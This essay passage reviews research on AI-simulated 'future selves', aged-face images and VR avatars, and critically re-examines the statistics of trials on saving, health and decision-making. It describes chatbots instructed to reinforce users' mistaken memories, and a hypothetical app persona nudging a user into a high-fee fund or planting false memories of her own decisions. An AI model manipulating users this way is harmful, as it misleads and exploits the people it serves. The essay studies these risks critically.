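AI can also change what people believe they have seen. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images. After an unrelated task, some saw the originals again and others saw versions that AI had altered, for example by adding soldiers to a scene. People who saw AI-generated videos of the altered images reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals, and were more confident in them. Software that simulates a future self does something similar when it ages a selfie and animates the result.

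Conversation can have a stronger effect than a questionnaire. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the questions contained a false detail, such as a car when the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered questions from a chatbot instructed to agree with them and elaborate on their mistakes. They later falsely remembered 36 per cent of the planted details, compared with 22 per cent for people who answered the same questions in a written survey and 11 per cent for people who were asked none of them.

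A week later, the chatbot group's figure was still about 37 per cent, but the difference had narrowed because people who had never been asked the misleading questions now got 20 per cent of the details wrong. The researchers also used a 2024 model and told it to reinforce errors. Their experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when told to reinforce errors, but not how often chatbots do so by accident.

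Children can even form false memories of entire events. An article in The Psychologist describes an experiment in which a researcher named Segovia built avatars of children and showed them swimming with whales. A week later, more than half of the primary-school children who had watched their own avatar believed they had really swum with whales.

None of this applies directly to invented futures, because the participants had a real past to misremember and Ana can't form a false memory of being 67. At worst, she will overestimate her chance of living the life she heard about, as people do with events they have imagined vividly, and perhaps start treating the seaside flat, which began as a line in a questionnaire, as a plan.

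But an AI future self also talks about the user's past and present, and the findings do apply to what it says about those. Ana's future self says it remembers worrying about money at 30. Suppose it adds, falsely, that she had already decided to save more before she opened the app. She agrees, and the character warmly elaborates, much as Chan's chatbot did. If she later remembers deciding beforehand, she won't be able to tell that the app influenced her. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to implant memories of invented events. About 30 per cent of people formed a false memory, rising to 46 per cent when the suggestion used personal details, asked people to imagine the event and came without a photograph of it. Future-self sessions routinely use personal details and ask the user to imagine events.

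### How much the personal touch adds

Large studies suggest that much of language models' persuasive effect comes from the information they give. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 models. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Models told to fill their case with facts and evidence were about 27 per cent more persuasive than models given only a basic instruction to persuade.

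*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reports a smaller experiment in which personal details mattered more. The 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, education, politics and a few similar facts, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg's study was far larger and covered many more issues and models, so it deserves more weight on how much tailoring usually adds.

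Both teams tailored their arguments to the listener, but neither tested an AI future self with the listener's own face and voice, like the one in Ana's app. A small effect of tailored arguments therefore doesn't show that Ana's face and voice add little, and the trust game suggests that a voice can matter even when the argument stays the same. We also can't infer much about pension contributions, which cost money every month, from opinions about politics.

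The political results still weaken one defence of simulations, that people will not respond to facts. Ana's provider might persuade many customers with a clear table of what 5 and 8 per cent would bring. But a message that appeals to a person's reason can still mislead her. In Hackenburg's experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

### The same simulation with a worse product

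One way to sort these influences is to keep the simulation and change its recommendation. Suppose the provider also sells a fund that charges 1.5 percentage points a year more than Ana's and performs no better before fees. The simulated older Ana says she is glad she switched to it. If Ana pays in 8 per cent of her salary and her present fund would grow by 3 per cent a year, switching would cut her pot at 67 from about £159,000 to about £118,000.

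Her own voice would make this advice sound as trustworthy as the advice to save more. The character would seem just as experienced, and could just as easily persuade her that she had been meaning to switch for months. These influences work whether or not the choice is good, so a sponsor can use them to promote anything.

If Ana discounts the future less, or cares more about the person she will be, the effect depends on whether she knows about the fees. If she knows, she has a stronger reason to refuse, because the missing £41,000 matters more to her. If she doesn't, she is easier to exploit, because she is eager to help her older self and has only the provider's word on how to do it. Either change corrects her neglect of the future, but she needs accurate information to benefit from it. A vivid picture of retirement can help correct that neglect by making her notice that she will need money,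 or it can mislead her by making an unlikely life seem probable.

The meta-analysis offers some support for calling this a correction. Imagining the future had a larger effect on groups prone to impulsive choices, such as people with obesity or an addiction, than on everyone else (effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.37). But everyone else also became more patient, presumably including some people who were already patient enough. A customer who saves a quarter of her salary and never takes a holiday isn't neglecting her future, and a warm conversation with a grateful simulation of herself at 67 would push her further in the wrong direction.

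## Trials of aged images, apps and virtual reality

For about fifteen years, researchers have tested whether picturing a later self changes how people save, shop and smoke. Most of these studies used an aged photograph or a virtual reality headset, without a language model. In the early experiments, participants said what they would do with hypothetical money. Later experiments recorded real deposits, grocery purchases and grades, and on the whole found less of an effect.

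### Imaginary money

*Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) reported four experiments with 153 people in all. In the first, 50 people with an average age of about 20 put on a headset and looked into a virtual mirror. Half saw a digital copy of their own face, and half saw the same face aged to about 70. After about a minute and a short chat with a research assistant, they imagined receiving $1,000 and divided it among a present for someone, an extravagant occasion, a checking account and a retirement fund. Those who had seen the older face allocated an average of $172 to the retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others.

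Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Here the figure was 3.5 per cent, but the team counted only differences in the direction it had predicted. Counting both directions, as most studies do, would double the figure to 7 per cent.

In the second experiment, 21 participants saw either their own aged face or another person's. To hide the purpose, the experimenter pretended that the session had finished early and offered some supposedly unrelated surveys about money. In one, participants chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one up to 75 days later, and were paid a third of one of their choices in real cash. People who had seen their own face were more patient across three tasks, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, seeing one's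 own aged face increases patience in a way that thinking about old age in general does not, but a sample of 21 is weak evidence for this.

In the third experiment, 42 students used an online slider to choose how much of their future pay, up to 10 per cent, would go into a retirement fund. Figures at each end showed what that would leave them to live on now and in retirement. Half the students also saw their aged face, which smiled as saving rose and looked sad as it fell. The other half saw their present face, which did the reverse. Students who saw their aged face chose 6.8 per cent, after the team dropped two outliers from that group, and those who saw their present face chose 5.2 per cent. Hershfield and colleagues wrote that they gave the faces emotions to nudge people. They then repeated the test on 40 adults with faces that never changed expression and got a similar gap, 6.2 per cent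 against 4.4, so the changing expressions did not fully explain the difference.

No group saw only the figures, so it is impossible to tell whether the older face raised saving or the younger one lowered it. Ana's provider would need to know, because its ordinary pension page has no face. The choices people made with the slider were also not binding. *Increasing saving with 'future-self' computer aged photos*, from the British government's money-guidance body, the Money and Pensions Service, makes similar criticisms. It calls the samples very small and notes that the exercise may have worked partly because it was fun.

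Most of these participants were students at prosperous universities. *Connecting to Your Future Self* (Sims, Bailenson and Carstensen, 2015) tested aged avatars on 97 students at a community college, an American two-year college that takes many people from poorer families. As in the earlier trials, the money was imaginary, and students who saw the aged version put more of it into savings.

A later experiment by the same group measured outcomes other than allocations. In *The future is now*, Sims, Raposo and colleagues randomly assigned 106 community-college students on a compulsory course to see an avatar of themselves, either aged or as they were. The students with aged avatars got more answers right on a test of financial knowledge. Seeing an aged face teaches no financial facts, so part of the explanation may be guessing. These students answered "don't know" less often, and if the questions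 were multiple choice, some of their guesses would have been right by luck. The paper's analysis fits this explanation, because greater confidence accounted for the extra correct answers, not the other way round. The students with aged avatars were also more interested in workshops about investing and retirement, though they did no more planning for nearer matters such as credit cards. Interest in a workshop is closer to saving than allocating an imaginary $1,000 is, but it doesn't show that the students saved more.

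### Convicted offenders in virtual reality

*Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior* (Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues, 2022), the study of offenders cited earlier on drinking and overspending, is weaker than its title suggests. It involved 24 Dutch men with an average age of 24, of whom four were in prison and the rest were in contact with the probation service. In virtual reality, each man first occupied an avatar of his present self and sorted cards with statements such as "I have debts" by whether they applied to him. He then moved into the body of a self ten years older and sorted the statements that applied into good for him and bad for him. Back in his present body, he saw a score based on the two piles. Finally, he recorded advice as his older self and listened to it as his younger self.

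A week later, 21 of the men answered a questionnaire about nine kinds of behaviour, including missing work, using drugs and stealing. They reported an average of 2.8 in the previous seven days, down from 3.3 before the session. If the session had no effect, a fall at least that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time, even on a one-sided test, so the main result was not statistically significant. The reported drops in drinking (from 11 men to 6) and overspending (from 15 to 11) came from checking all nine behaviours separately afterwards, which makes it more likely that some would appear to change by chance.

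The experiment had no control group. The team later gave the questionnaire twice, a week apart, to 23 other offenders who had not used the headset, and their reported behaviour barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.1. This comparison is weaker than it appears because the men were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those who used the headset started from a worse week. People who have just had an unusually bad week tend to have a more ordinary one next, even without virtual reality. Men under supervision also have some reason to give reassuring answers, especially after an exercise about which of their habits were bad for them.

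One measure got worse. A week after the session, the men felt that life held fewer opportunities than they had thought just after it. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that the exercise made them notice how far their past choices had narrowed their options, and that this may be a necessary step towards changing. The exercise may instead have discouraged them, and the sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

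### The Mexican pension trial in full

Robalino and colleagues' trial in Mexico avoids most of these weaknesses. It was large and randomised, it used real money, and the results came from the pension fund's records rather than customers' memories.

Each client received eight messages over a month, by email, text or notification. The treatment group got invitations on three themes. One appealed to curiosity by asking whether they wanted to see how they would look in old age. Another appealed to mystery: "Your future self has a message for you. Click here and find out!" An email version added that the future self didn't want to keep waiting. The third used urgency, offering the old-age filter "for a limited time". The control group got reminders to save that didn't mention a photograph, though some were also urgent ("Don't waste more time").

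Clients who clicked found a camera, not a message from their future self. After they took a selfie, they saw the question about saving, which the people running the trial had written. The line still brought clients to the selfie page. The main article counts only each client's first visit to that page, and the old-age theme led with 44 per cent of first visits, followed by the future self with 39 per cent and the limited offer with 17 per cent. But the supplement by Robalino and colleagues analyses every message sent, and the future self did best in that analysis. Its figures imply that about 13 in 100 emails on that theme brought a visit, compared with 10 for the old-age theme and 11 for the limited offer.

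| | Ordinary reminders | Invited to see aged face |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the selfie page | – | 45% |
| Took a selfie | – | 28% |
| Clicked through to the savings page | – | 10.5% |
| Signed up for recurring deposits | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Made any voluntary contribution | 14.9% | 14.8% |
| Made a one-time contribution | 1.5% (355 people) | 1.7% (412 people) |

Before the trial, Robalino and colleagues preregistered two main outcomes, recurring deposits and any voluntary contribution. Researchers preregister by publicly recording which results they will judge a trial by, so that they can't pick the most flattering one later. Neither outcome changed significantly, and both were slightly lower among clients invited to see their aged face. The team added one-time contributions afterwards, explaining that the measure was of practical interest and that they should have included it from the start.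 They disclose the addition openly in the article, but the abstract reports the added measure first.

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 355 and 412 people about 4 per cent of the time. That passes the usual threshold for a single planned test, but not the stricter threshold of about 1.7 per cent that statisticians commonly apply when there are three outcomes to choose from. The gap could well be real, but it could also be the kind of fluke that preregistration is meant to catch.

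If the difference is real and the picture prompted all 57 extra people to contribute, there was one extra contributor for every 120 of the 6,843 people who took a selfie. The students in 2011 had raised their hypothetical saving by about a third after seeing a similar face.

The figures for money look far more impressive but are less reliable. One-time contributions were 54 per cent higher in the treatment group, at about 1.68 million pesos against 1.09 million. A few large payments can produce a difference like that when so few people pay anything. Averaged over everyone, the difference is 24 pesos per person, or about $1.20, and the margin of error given in the supplement runs from the treatment group contributing roughly 11 pesos less per person to contributing 60 pesos more. The article's most quotable claim, that a national version would generate 470 pesos of saving for each peso spent,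 is based on multiplying the 24 pesos by the app's 2.2 million users. The claim therefore has the same margin of error, and the true figure could be more than twice as high or below zero.

Even if the true effect were a tenth of the estimate, the images cost so little that they would still yield 47 pesos of saving per peso spent, which few policies can match. But the customers were moving their own money into their pensions. Whether that was a gain depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money, which nobody recorded.

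The clients were also unusual in that they had already installed an app for making contributions. Almost 15 per cent of the control group made a voluntary contribution that month, whereas fewer than 0.5 per cent of Mexican account holders do so in a whole year. The picture might have a larger effect on people who never think about their pensions, or it might have none.

The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the aged face. Clients in the treatment group received a game, a mystery and a picture, while those in the control group received only a reminder. Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that the invitations may just have made people pay more attention to the decision. To test this, a pension fund would have to send a third group something equally intriguing but unrelated to aging.

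### Dutch students with an app or a headset

*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether these methods change people over months. The researchers randomly divided 321 first-year students in the Netherlands, nearly nine in ten of them women, into three groups of 107. All the students set goals for the year, the month and the week. One group did nothing further. Another used a smartphone app for about five minutes a day over three weeks. A scripted chatbot in the app gave them exercises, and about every other day the app invited them to "connect" with an avatar of themselves ten years older by touching its finger on the screen. The third group had three half-hour sessions in virtual reality, where they asked their older self questions, then switched into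 the older self's body and answered them.

After three weeks, the students in both future-self groups pictured their future selves more vividly, felt more connected to them and felt better about them than the goal-setting group did. The gains ranged from *d* = 0.35 to 0.49, where *d*, like the *g* in the meta-analysis of imagined futures, is a number of standard deviations. Because the trial had a proper comparison group, these moderate effects are much better established than any result in the offender study.

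Over the next six months, vividness and connectedness lost most of their gains, which had not been large. This loss is described in the abstract as a "small decline". Vividness in the app group had risen by 0.49 and then dropped by 0.36 relative to the comparison group, leaving a gain of about 0.13. The same group's gain in connectedness shrank from 0.43 to about 0.07. Only the warmer feelings about the future self mostly lasted.

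Behaviour changed less. The students reported no less self-defeating behaviour, such as missing classes, and were no less impulsive. They were no more committed to their goals for the year, and their grades, taken from university records, were no different. But students in the virtual-reality group reported doing much better on their weekly goals (*d* = 0.88), while the app made no difference to them.

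That result is hard to credit to the headset. A researcher met the virtual-reality students in person each week, helped them set the next goal and checked that it was specific and achievable, while the app users got no such help. Reporting to someone every week can itself keep people focused on a goal. Van Gelder and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for further study. The students also rated their own success, partly by saying how often they had thought about the goal. On the goals they had set for the month, the groups did equally well.

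The app may have failed partly because people stopped opening it. In the first week, 41 per cent of users checked in every day, but by the third week only 17 per cent did. Psychology and education students who volunteer for such a study may also plan ahead more than most people already, which would leave less to improve.

### Steps, groceries, smoking and sunscreen

Health ought to suit these methods, because bad habits harm the same person decades later. *The effect of identity-related interventions on physical activity- and smoking-related identities* describes a laboratory experiment with avatars that lost weight when people exercised and gained it when they stopped. People did more repetitions when the avatar looked like them than when it was a generic figure. The experiment was a single session with 53 people, and the reviewers scored its quality at 40 per cent.

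Mönninghoff, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of a Future-Self Avatar Mobile Health Intervention (FutureMe)*, built a similar idea into an app and tested it for 12 weeks in Switzerland. The app showed users a cartoon of themselves aged by 20 years. The avatar's fitness depended on the steps their phone counted, and its heart, bones and blood sugar depended on their food purchases, which the app read from their supermarket loyalty cards. The control group's app had the same tracking and advice but showed text and charts instead of the avatar. This trial isolates the effect of the future self more cleanly than any other described here, and its outcomes did not rely on self-reports.

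Only 30 of the 95 people who started the trial finished it. The median number of daily steps in the avatar group rose by 242, from about 4,315 to 4,557. This increase was not significant, and it compares 41 people at the start with the 12 who still had data at the end. The control group's shopping was significantly healthier than the avatar group's at the end, though it had also looked somewhat healthier at the start. People with the avatar reported more motivation of their own to live healthily, so in this trial too, there was a change in how people felt but no clear change in what they did. But Mönninghoff and colleagues had planned for at least 74 participants to detect an increase of around 1,500 steps. With 30, the trial could have missed a useful effect, so it is poor evidence that avatars don't work.

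Eight in ten participants joined through a large Swiss health insurer. Both insurers and their customers benefit when customers walk more, so their interests align better here than in some other cases. They would align less well if the insurer also based premiums on what customers bought.

The best result on real behaviour comes from a smoking trial. *Internet-Based Photoaging Within Australian Pharmacies to Promote Smoking Cessation* (Burford, Jiwa and colleagues, 2013) recruited 160 smokers aged 18 to 30. All of them got standard advice on quitting, and half also saw two pictures of their older face, one as a lifelong smoker and one as a non-smoker. Six months later, 22 of the 80 who saw the pictures said they had quit, compared with 5 of the other 80. Breath tests confirmed 11 quitters in the first group and 1 in the second. *Photoaging Mobile Apps* (Brinker and Seeger, 2015) cites this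 trial for a 21 per cent increase in quitting, which matches the percentage-point difference in self-reports. The difference on the breath tests was about 12 percentage points. That is still a big effect for a few minutes in a pharmacy, and big enough that the trial is worth repeating with more people.

Brinker's group later made free apps that do the same to a selfie. *Effect of a Face-Aging Mobile App–Based Intervention on Skin Cancer Protection Behavior* reports a trial of one, Sunface, in Brazilian secondary schools, with whole classes assigned at random. The app shows how a pupil's skin might look 5 to 25 years ahead with different amounts of sun. Self-reported daily sunscreen use rose from about 15 to 23 per cent over six months in the classes that used the app, and did not change significantly in the others. Pupils saw the pictures during a lesson on sun protection, with classmates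 watching, so the lesson or the classmates may explain part of the increase.

Aged images might have worked better for smoking and sunburn than for pensions because tobacco and sunlight age the skin, so the picture shows a consequence of the choice. The smokers also got a balanced presentation, since two photographs let them compare both outcomes. Ana's face at 67 will look much the same whether she saves 5 per cent or 8, so no pair of pictures could show her what the extra 3 per cent would do.

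The design of the most recent study, *Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour* (Raad, Huijg and van Bodegom, 2026), is too weak to support the claim in its title. Its participants were 659 visitors to a Dutch music festival, well over half of whom had been drinking or taking drugs. Each visitor either used a Snapchat ageing filter while listening to a three-minute reflection, got an estimate of their life expectancy, or danced in a suit that imitates the stiffness of old age. There was no untreated group. Intentions to live healthily rose from 5.67 to 5.73 on a seven-point scale between two questionnaires a few minutes apart, and the rise was not significant among people who used the filter. The behaviour measured was a single choice of snack at the end. People with stronger intentions were more likely to choose tomatoes or nuts over sweets,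 but that might have been true before they arrived.

### Feeling closer and acting differently

Seeing their own face aged, or spending a few sessions with an older avatar, can make people feel closer to their future selves for a few weeks. The Dutch student trial is good evidence of this. The evidence that people then act differently is much weaker, especially for outcomes that are harder to fake or achieve. Imaginary pension contributions rose by a third, while real one-time contributions rose by 0.2 percentage points. Grades, recurring deposits and monthly goals did not change. Smoking is the exception, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one trial with a dozen confirmed quitters.

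Some of this gap is to be expected. Feeling connected to a future self gives people a motive, but they may still lack spare cash or fail to get up for a nine o'clock lecture. Many of the habits in these trials also needed daily effort while the feeling was already fading. If that is the problem, the methods should work best on one-off decisions like Ana's. As Hershfield and colleagues pointed out in 2011, most employees choose a pension contribution once and rarely revisit it. That is also a risk for Ana, because the 8 per cent will still leave her pay every month even if the effect of meeting her older self wears off by Friday. The Mexican results offer only mixed support for the idea that one-off decisions are easier to influence, because sign-ups for recurring deposits, which take a single decision, didn't increase.

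A technique that changes the decision of only one client in 400 may still override that client's autonomy. The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent in the share of clients who paid in could mean that each client became very slightly more willing to save. It could equally mean that the picture had no effect on nearly everyone and decided the matter for 57 people. Whether those 57 were treated well depends on how the picture affected their thinking and whether they could afford the money, and the percentage measures neither. If the effect held across the app's 2.2 million users, more than 4,000 people a month would pay in because of the picture.

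The fund also told thousands of clients that their future self had a message for them. If that claim was misleading, it misled the clients who clicked and paid nothing as well as those who paid. A strong influence can also be proper. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray, for example, may change her mind completely. The trials were designed to measure only how much an influence moves people, which is a separate question from whether it respects them.

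Small effects matter indirectly to the ethics, because they limit what a sponsor can say in its defence. In the Mexican figures, the average gain was 24 pesos per person, with an uncertainty larger than that. A provider with similar results would have trouble justifying even a mild deception on the grounds that it rescues customers from poverty in old age. An honest version would be easier to justify, because it would need to achieve very little to be worth its cost.

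None of these trials shows the limit of what Ana's app could do. Participants looked at a photograph, followed a script or supplied the older self's answers themselves. Ana's app uses her questionnaire to simulate an older self that can reply to her.

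## Experiments with conversational AI future selves

In 2024, researchers began testing AI simulations of people's older selves that could hold an unscripted conversation. They have almost always measured the effects with questionnaires, usually minutes after the conversation. Their experiments can therefore show how people felt about the future and which option they preferred that day, but not whether anyone went on to save more or change careers.

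### The first chatbot

In the first test of the Future You chatbot, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 and kept 344 after removing those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. The study was preregistered and compared four groups. One group answered the life-story questionnaire, then exchanged typed messages with a simulation of themselves at age 60 for 10 to 30 minutes. Another answered the questionnaire but had no conversation. A third chatted with an ordinary virtual assistant, and the fourth only filled in the surveys before and after. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The table gives the average change in each group on seven-point scales.

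| | AI future self | Questionnaire only | Ordinary chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.21 |
| All negative emotions | −0.63 | −0.07 | −0.38 | +0.07 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.22 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Similarity to future self | +0.58 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Vividness of future self | +0.47 | +0.33 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Anxiety fell significantly more with the AI future self than with the questionnaire or the surveys alone, but the difference from the ordinary chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. The ordinary chatbot also produced more than half the improvement in negative emotions overall. Some of the relief probably came from having a pleasant chat with a computer, whether or not it simulated a future self.

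Answering a written questionnaire about their hopes for age 60, with no AI involved, gave people about half the gain in future self-continuity and made the future nearly as vivid as the conversation did. The conversation most clearly added a feeling of similarity to the future self, as one would expect when the character is built from the user's own answers. That may be the least useful addition, because students in the empty-chair study who felt more similar to their future selves were less likely to act on their intentions.

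Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people how much they consider the future consequences of their actions, but didn't measure behaviour. The score hardly changed (−0.01) for those who had talked with their simulated future self. Optimism, self-esteem and self-reflection didn't change significantly either.

The final groups were also uneven, with 73 people in the AI group, 76 in the questionnaire group, 92 in the surveys-only group and 103 in the ordinary chatbot group. If all four started at about 100, the two that required the long questionnaire lost roughly a quarter of their members. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in the idea than those who left. The statistics reported for the anxiety test fit a sample of 380, but the four groups total 344, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

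### Text, voice or a moving face

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether a more lifelike future self works better. They divided 92 Americans aged 18 to 40 into four groups of 23. One group met their future self as typed text, one as a cloned voice, and one as an animated face with that voice. The fourth talked to a chatbot with a stock voice and neutral face. All four groups used Claude 4.

Each version of the future self raised future self-continuity more than the neutral chatbot did, by 0.60 points for text, 0.74 for the animated face and 0.76 for voice. No version did better than another, and Albrecht and colleagues conclude that a cheap text system can work as well as an expensive avatar. That may well be true, but with groups of 23, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about 0.8 of a standard deviation. If an animated face were moderately better than text,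 the experiment would probably not detect it.

In their abstract, Albrecht and colleagues also report better emotional well-being and motivation than in the control group, but their results don't support that. Some of these scores rose within particular groups, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the neutral chatbot group on emotions, motivation or hope. The fall in anxiety seen in 2024 therefore didn't recur, although the trial may have been too small to detect it. The two studies also differed in which parts of future self-continuity improved. Similarity to the future self changed most in 2024 but showed no significant effect in 2025, when people pictured their future selves more vividly in all three versions and more positively in two.

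Users who rated the conversation as more persuasive also reported larger gains in future self-continuity. The correlation was 0.39, so persuasiveness ratings account for about 15 per cent of the variation in those gains. Albrecht and colleagues treat persuasiveness as one of the main reasons these systems work. If they are right, a designer who wants to help users feel closer to their future selves has a reason to make the character as persuasive as possible.

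The correlation doesn't establish that persuasiveness made people feel closer to their future selves. People rated both in the same survey just after the conversation, so those who felt close to their older self may have decided in retrospect that the conversation was persuasive. A third factor, such as initial enthusiasm, could also explain both ratings. Someone keen on the idea from the start would write fuller answers, get a better character, enjoy the session more and rate everything higher. Persuasiveness also can't easily explain why the future selves beat the neutral chatbot, because users didn't rate them significantly more persuasive. To test whether persuasiveness has an effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more and less persuasive versions of the same character.

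The format seemed to change what people talked about. In the text version, about 53 per cent of messages concerned careers, business and advice. In the animated-face version, the most common subject was life and the future in general, at 31 per cent. Each group had only 23 people, so a few talkative users could shift these figures. But if the pattern is real, Ana might ask harder questions about fees in a text chat than when looking at her own aged face.

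### Letters from three years ahead

*Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested AI versions of the letter exercise that preceded these systems. Thirty-six Korean students and recent graduates each wrote a letter to themselves three years in the future. Twelve then wrote the reply themselves, twelve received a reply from GPT-4o playing their future self, and twelve chatted with that character for about 15 minutes.

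People who received AI letters were the most satisfied, at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for those who wrote their own reply and 5.2 for those who chatted. The three groups gained about equally on everything the exercise was meant to improve, including career goals, stress and connection with the future self. A week later, future self-continuity had dropped from 5.7 to 5.3, close to its starting level of 5.2, although people still pictured their futures more clearly than before the exercise. With 12 people in each group and no comparison group that skipped the exercise, the study can't show that the methods are equivalent, or even that any of them caused the gains. But it found no sign that the AI added to the lasting benefit.

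Jeon and colleagues print some of the replies, which differ in tone. One participant, writing as their own future self, reported that work was often boring, that the plan would take another two years, and that they still hadn't met anyone. The AI letter, sent to someone who hoped to become a reporter at a particular news organisation, was written as a busy second-year reporter there who was happy and regretted nothing. The instructions had asked the model to be positive yet realistic. Two letters prove little, but people writing their own reply were at least aware of the risk of being too optimistic, and one worried about producing "a rosy fantasy".

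Readers of the AI letters tended to accept them as authentic, and one said the letter was exactly what they would have written. One reader found it "somewhat scary" to see their writing style and values copied so well. People who chatted with the character were more likely to see it as a friend or a careers adviser. Some used it as a fortune-teller and asked how their careers would turn out.

Albrecht and colleagues cite similar mixed reactions to a future-self app for young people's mental health. In user tests, 85 per cent valued its clarity about goals and the freedom to use it without being judged, but half found its answers formulaic at stressful moments.

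### Choosing between two lives

The December 2025 experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues bears most directly on Ana because it recorded a choice. The 192 participants first named their two options, A and B, and the one they were leaning towards. Some then talked to a future self who had chosen A, some to one who had chosen B, and some to both. A fourth group talked to both and to a third character, who had lived a life that the AI suggested. The researchers asked the control group, who talked to no one, to think about the decision in their usual way and continue when they were ready. Everyone then gave their preference again.

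Poonsiriwong and colleagues write in their abstract that meeting a single avatar "significantly increased" movement towards its option, but in the results they call the same findings marginally significant. The p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone) were 0.068 for option A and 0.054 for option B, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers justify the looser standard by pointing out that seven minutes is a short time to influence a complicated decision.

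The published shares don't seem to support even those values. The following calculation is our own and not from the paper. It applies an ordinary two-proportion test to the A group, in which 7 of 38 people switched to A, compared with 3 of 37 in the control group:

- share switching in the two groups combined: 10 / 75 = 0.133
- typical gap from chance alone: √(0.133 × 0.867 × (1/38 + 1/37)) = 0.0785
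- observed gap divided by typical gap: (0.184 − 0.081) / 0.0785 = 1.31

A ratio at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The table shows the same test for the other groups, using the whole numbers of people closest to the published percentages.

| Outcome | Control | AI future self | p in the paper | p recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met A only, switched to A | 8.1% (3 of 37) | 18.4% (7 of 38) | 0.068 | 0.19 |
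| Met B only, switched to B | 5.3% (2 of 37) | 15.4% (6 of 39) | 0.054 | 0.16 |
| Met A and B, switched either way | 10.8% (4 of 37) | 34.2% (13 of 38) | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Met A, B and a new option, chose the new one | 2.7% (1 of 37) | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The recalculation agrees with the paper for the groups that met two or three future selves, but not for those that met one. A slip in the reported figures may partly explain the mismatch. Elsewhere in the results, Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that 2.7 per cent of the control group, or one person, switched to B, which also fits their total of four switchers. With one person instead of two, the test gives 0.056, almost exactly their figure. The strength of the B result therefore depends on whether one or two people in the control group switched. No similar correction is apparent for the A result.

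Poonsiriwong and colleagues say they used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small groups. The usual two-sided version gives p-values of 0.31 for A, 0.26 for B, 0.026 for the balanced group and 0.030 for the new option. The p-values they report for the last two match the one-sided version, which counts only differences in the expected direction. With four comparisons, a common correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which none of the results meets.

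A single avatar may still have some influence. The A and B results are in the same direction, and a test that combines them gives a p-value of about 0.05. The percentages may also understate the effect, because nobody can switch to an option they already prefer. At the start, 107 of the 192 participants were leaning towards A. If the groups were typical of the sample, the seven people who switched to A came from only about 17 who could have, compared with three of about 16 in the control group. Meeting one future self more likely than not steers people towards its choice, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The true rate of switching to A could plausibly be anywhere from 5 percentage points below the control group's to 25 points above it.

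### Why two futures moved more people than one

More people switched options after meeting both future selves than after meeting one, although showing both sides might be expected to restrain persuasion. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted switches. They counted switches in either direction for people who met both characters, but only switches towards the character's option for people who met one.

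Participants switched to each option at similar rates whether they met one character or both. Of the 38 people who met both characters, eight switched to A, compared with seven of the 38 who met only A. Five switched to B, compared with six of the 39 who met only B. Meeting the rival future self seems not to have made either character less persuasive to individual participants. The group as a whole ended up less skewed towards one option because the characters influenced people in opposite directions.

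People leaning towards medicine may have changed their minds for good reasons, having never seriously pictured engineering before. Or their preference may have been weak enough that a warm conversation with anyone who chose engineering would unsettle it, and a different character on a different day would unsettle it again. The experiment didn't measure how thoughtfully anyone decided, although UCLA Anderson Review's account of the study concludes that multiple futures help people weigh trade-offs "more thoughtfully". The nearest measure was decisional conflict, a questionnaire score for how uncertain and torn people feel about a choice, and the change in that score didn't differ significantly between groups.

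Decisional conflict fell significantly only in the group that met just B. Its members also became less uncertain and reported a stronger sense of agency, the feeling that they can influence how things turn out. This could be a chance result, since many tests were run. If it is real, people who saw only one side felt more sure of themselves afterwards, and a company could truthfully report that its one-sided simulation leaves customers feeling empowered.

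### What the control group did not get

The avatar groups spent at least seven minutes discussing their decision aloud with an avatar that replied, while the control group thought about it alone and clicked a button. The aged face was therefore only one of several differences between the groups.

An ordinary AI conversation can change people's minds without simulating a future self. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that AI-written counterarguments led people to reverse their judgements in moral dilemmas with no objectively right answer, especially when they had little confidence in their first answer. Trolley problems are very different from career choices, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues deliberately asked for decisions that people were unsure about, so their participants may have been easy to persuade by any means. The decision scientist Simon van Baal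 told Science News that he would have liked the control group to talk to another person, as people with hard decisions usually do.

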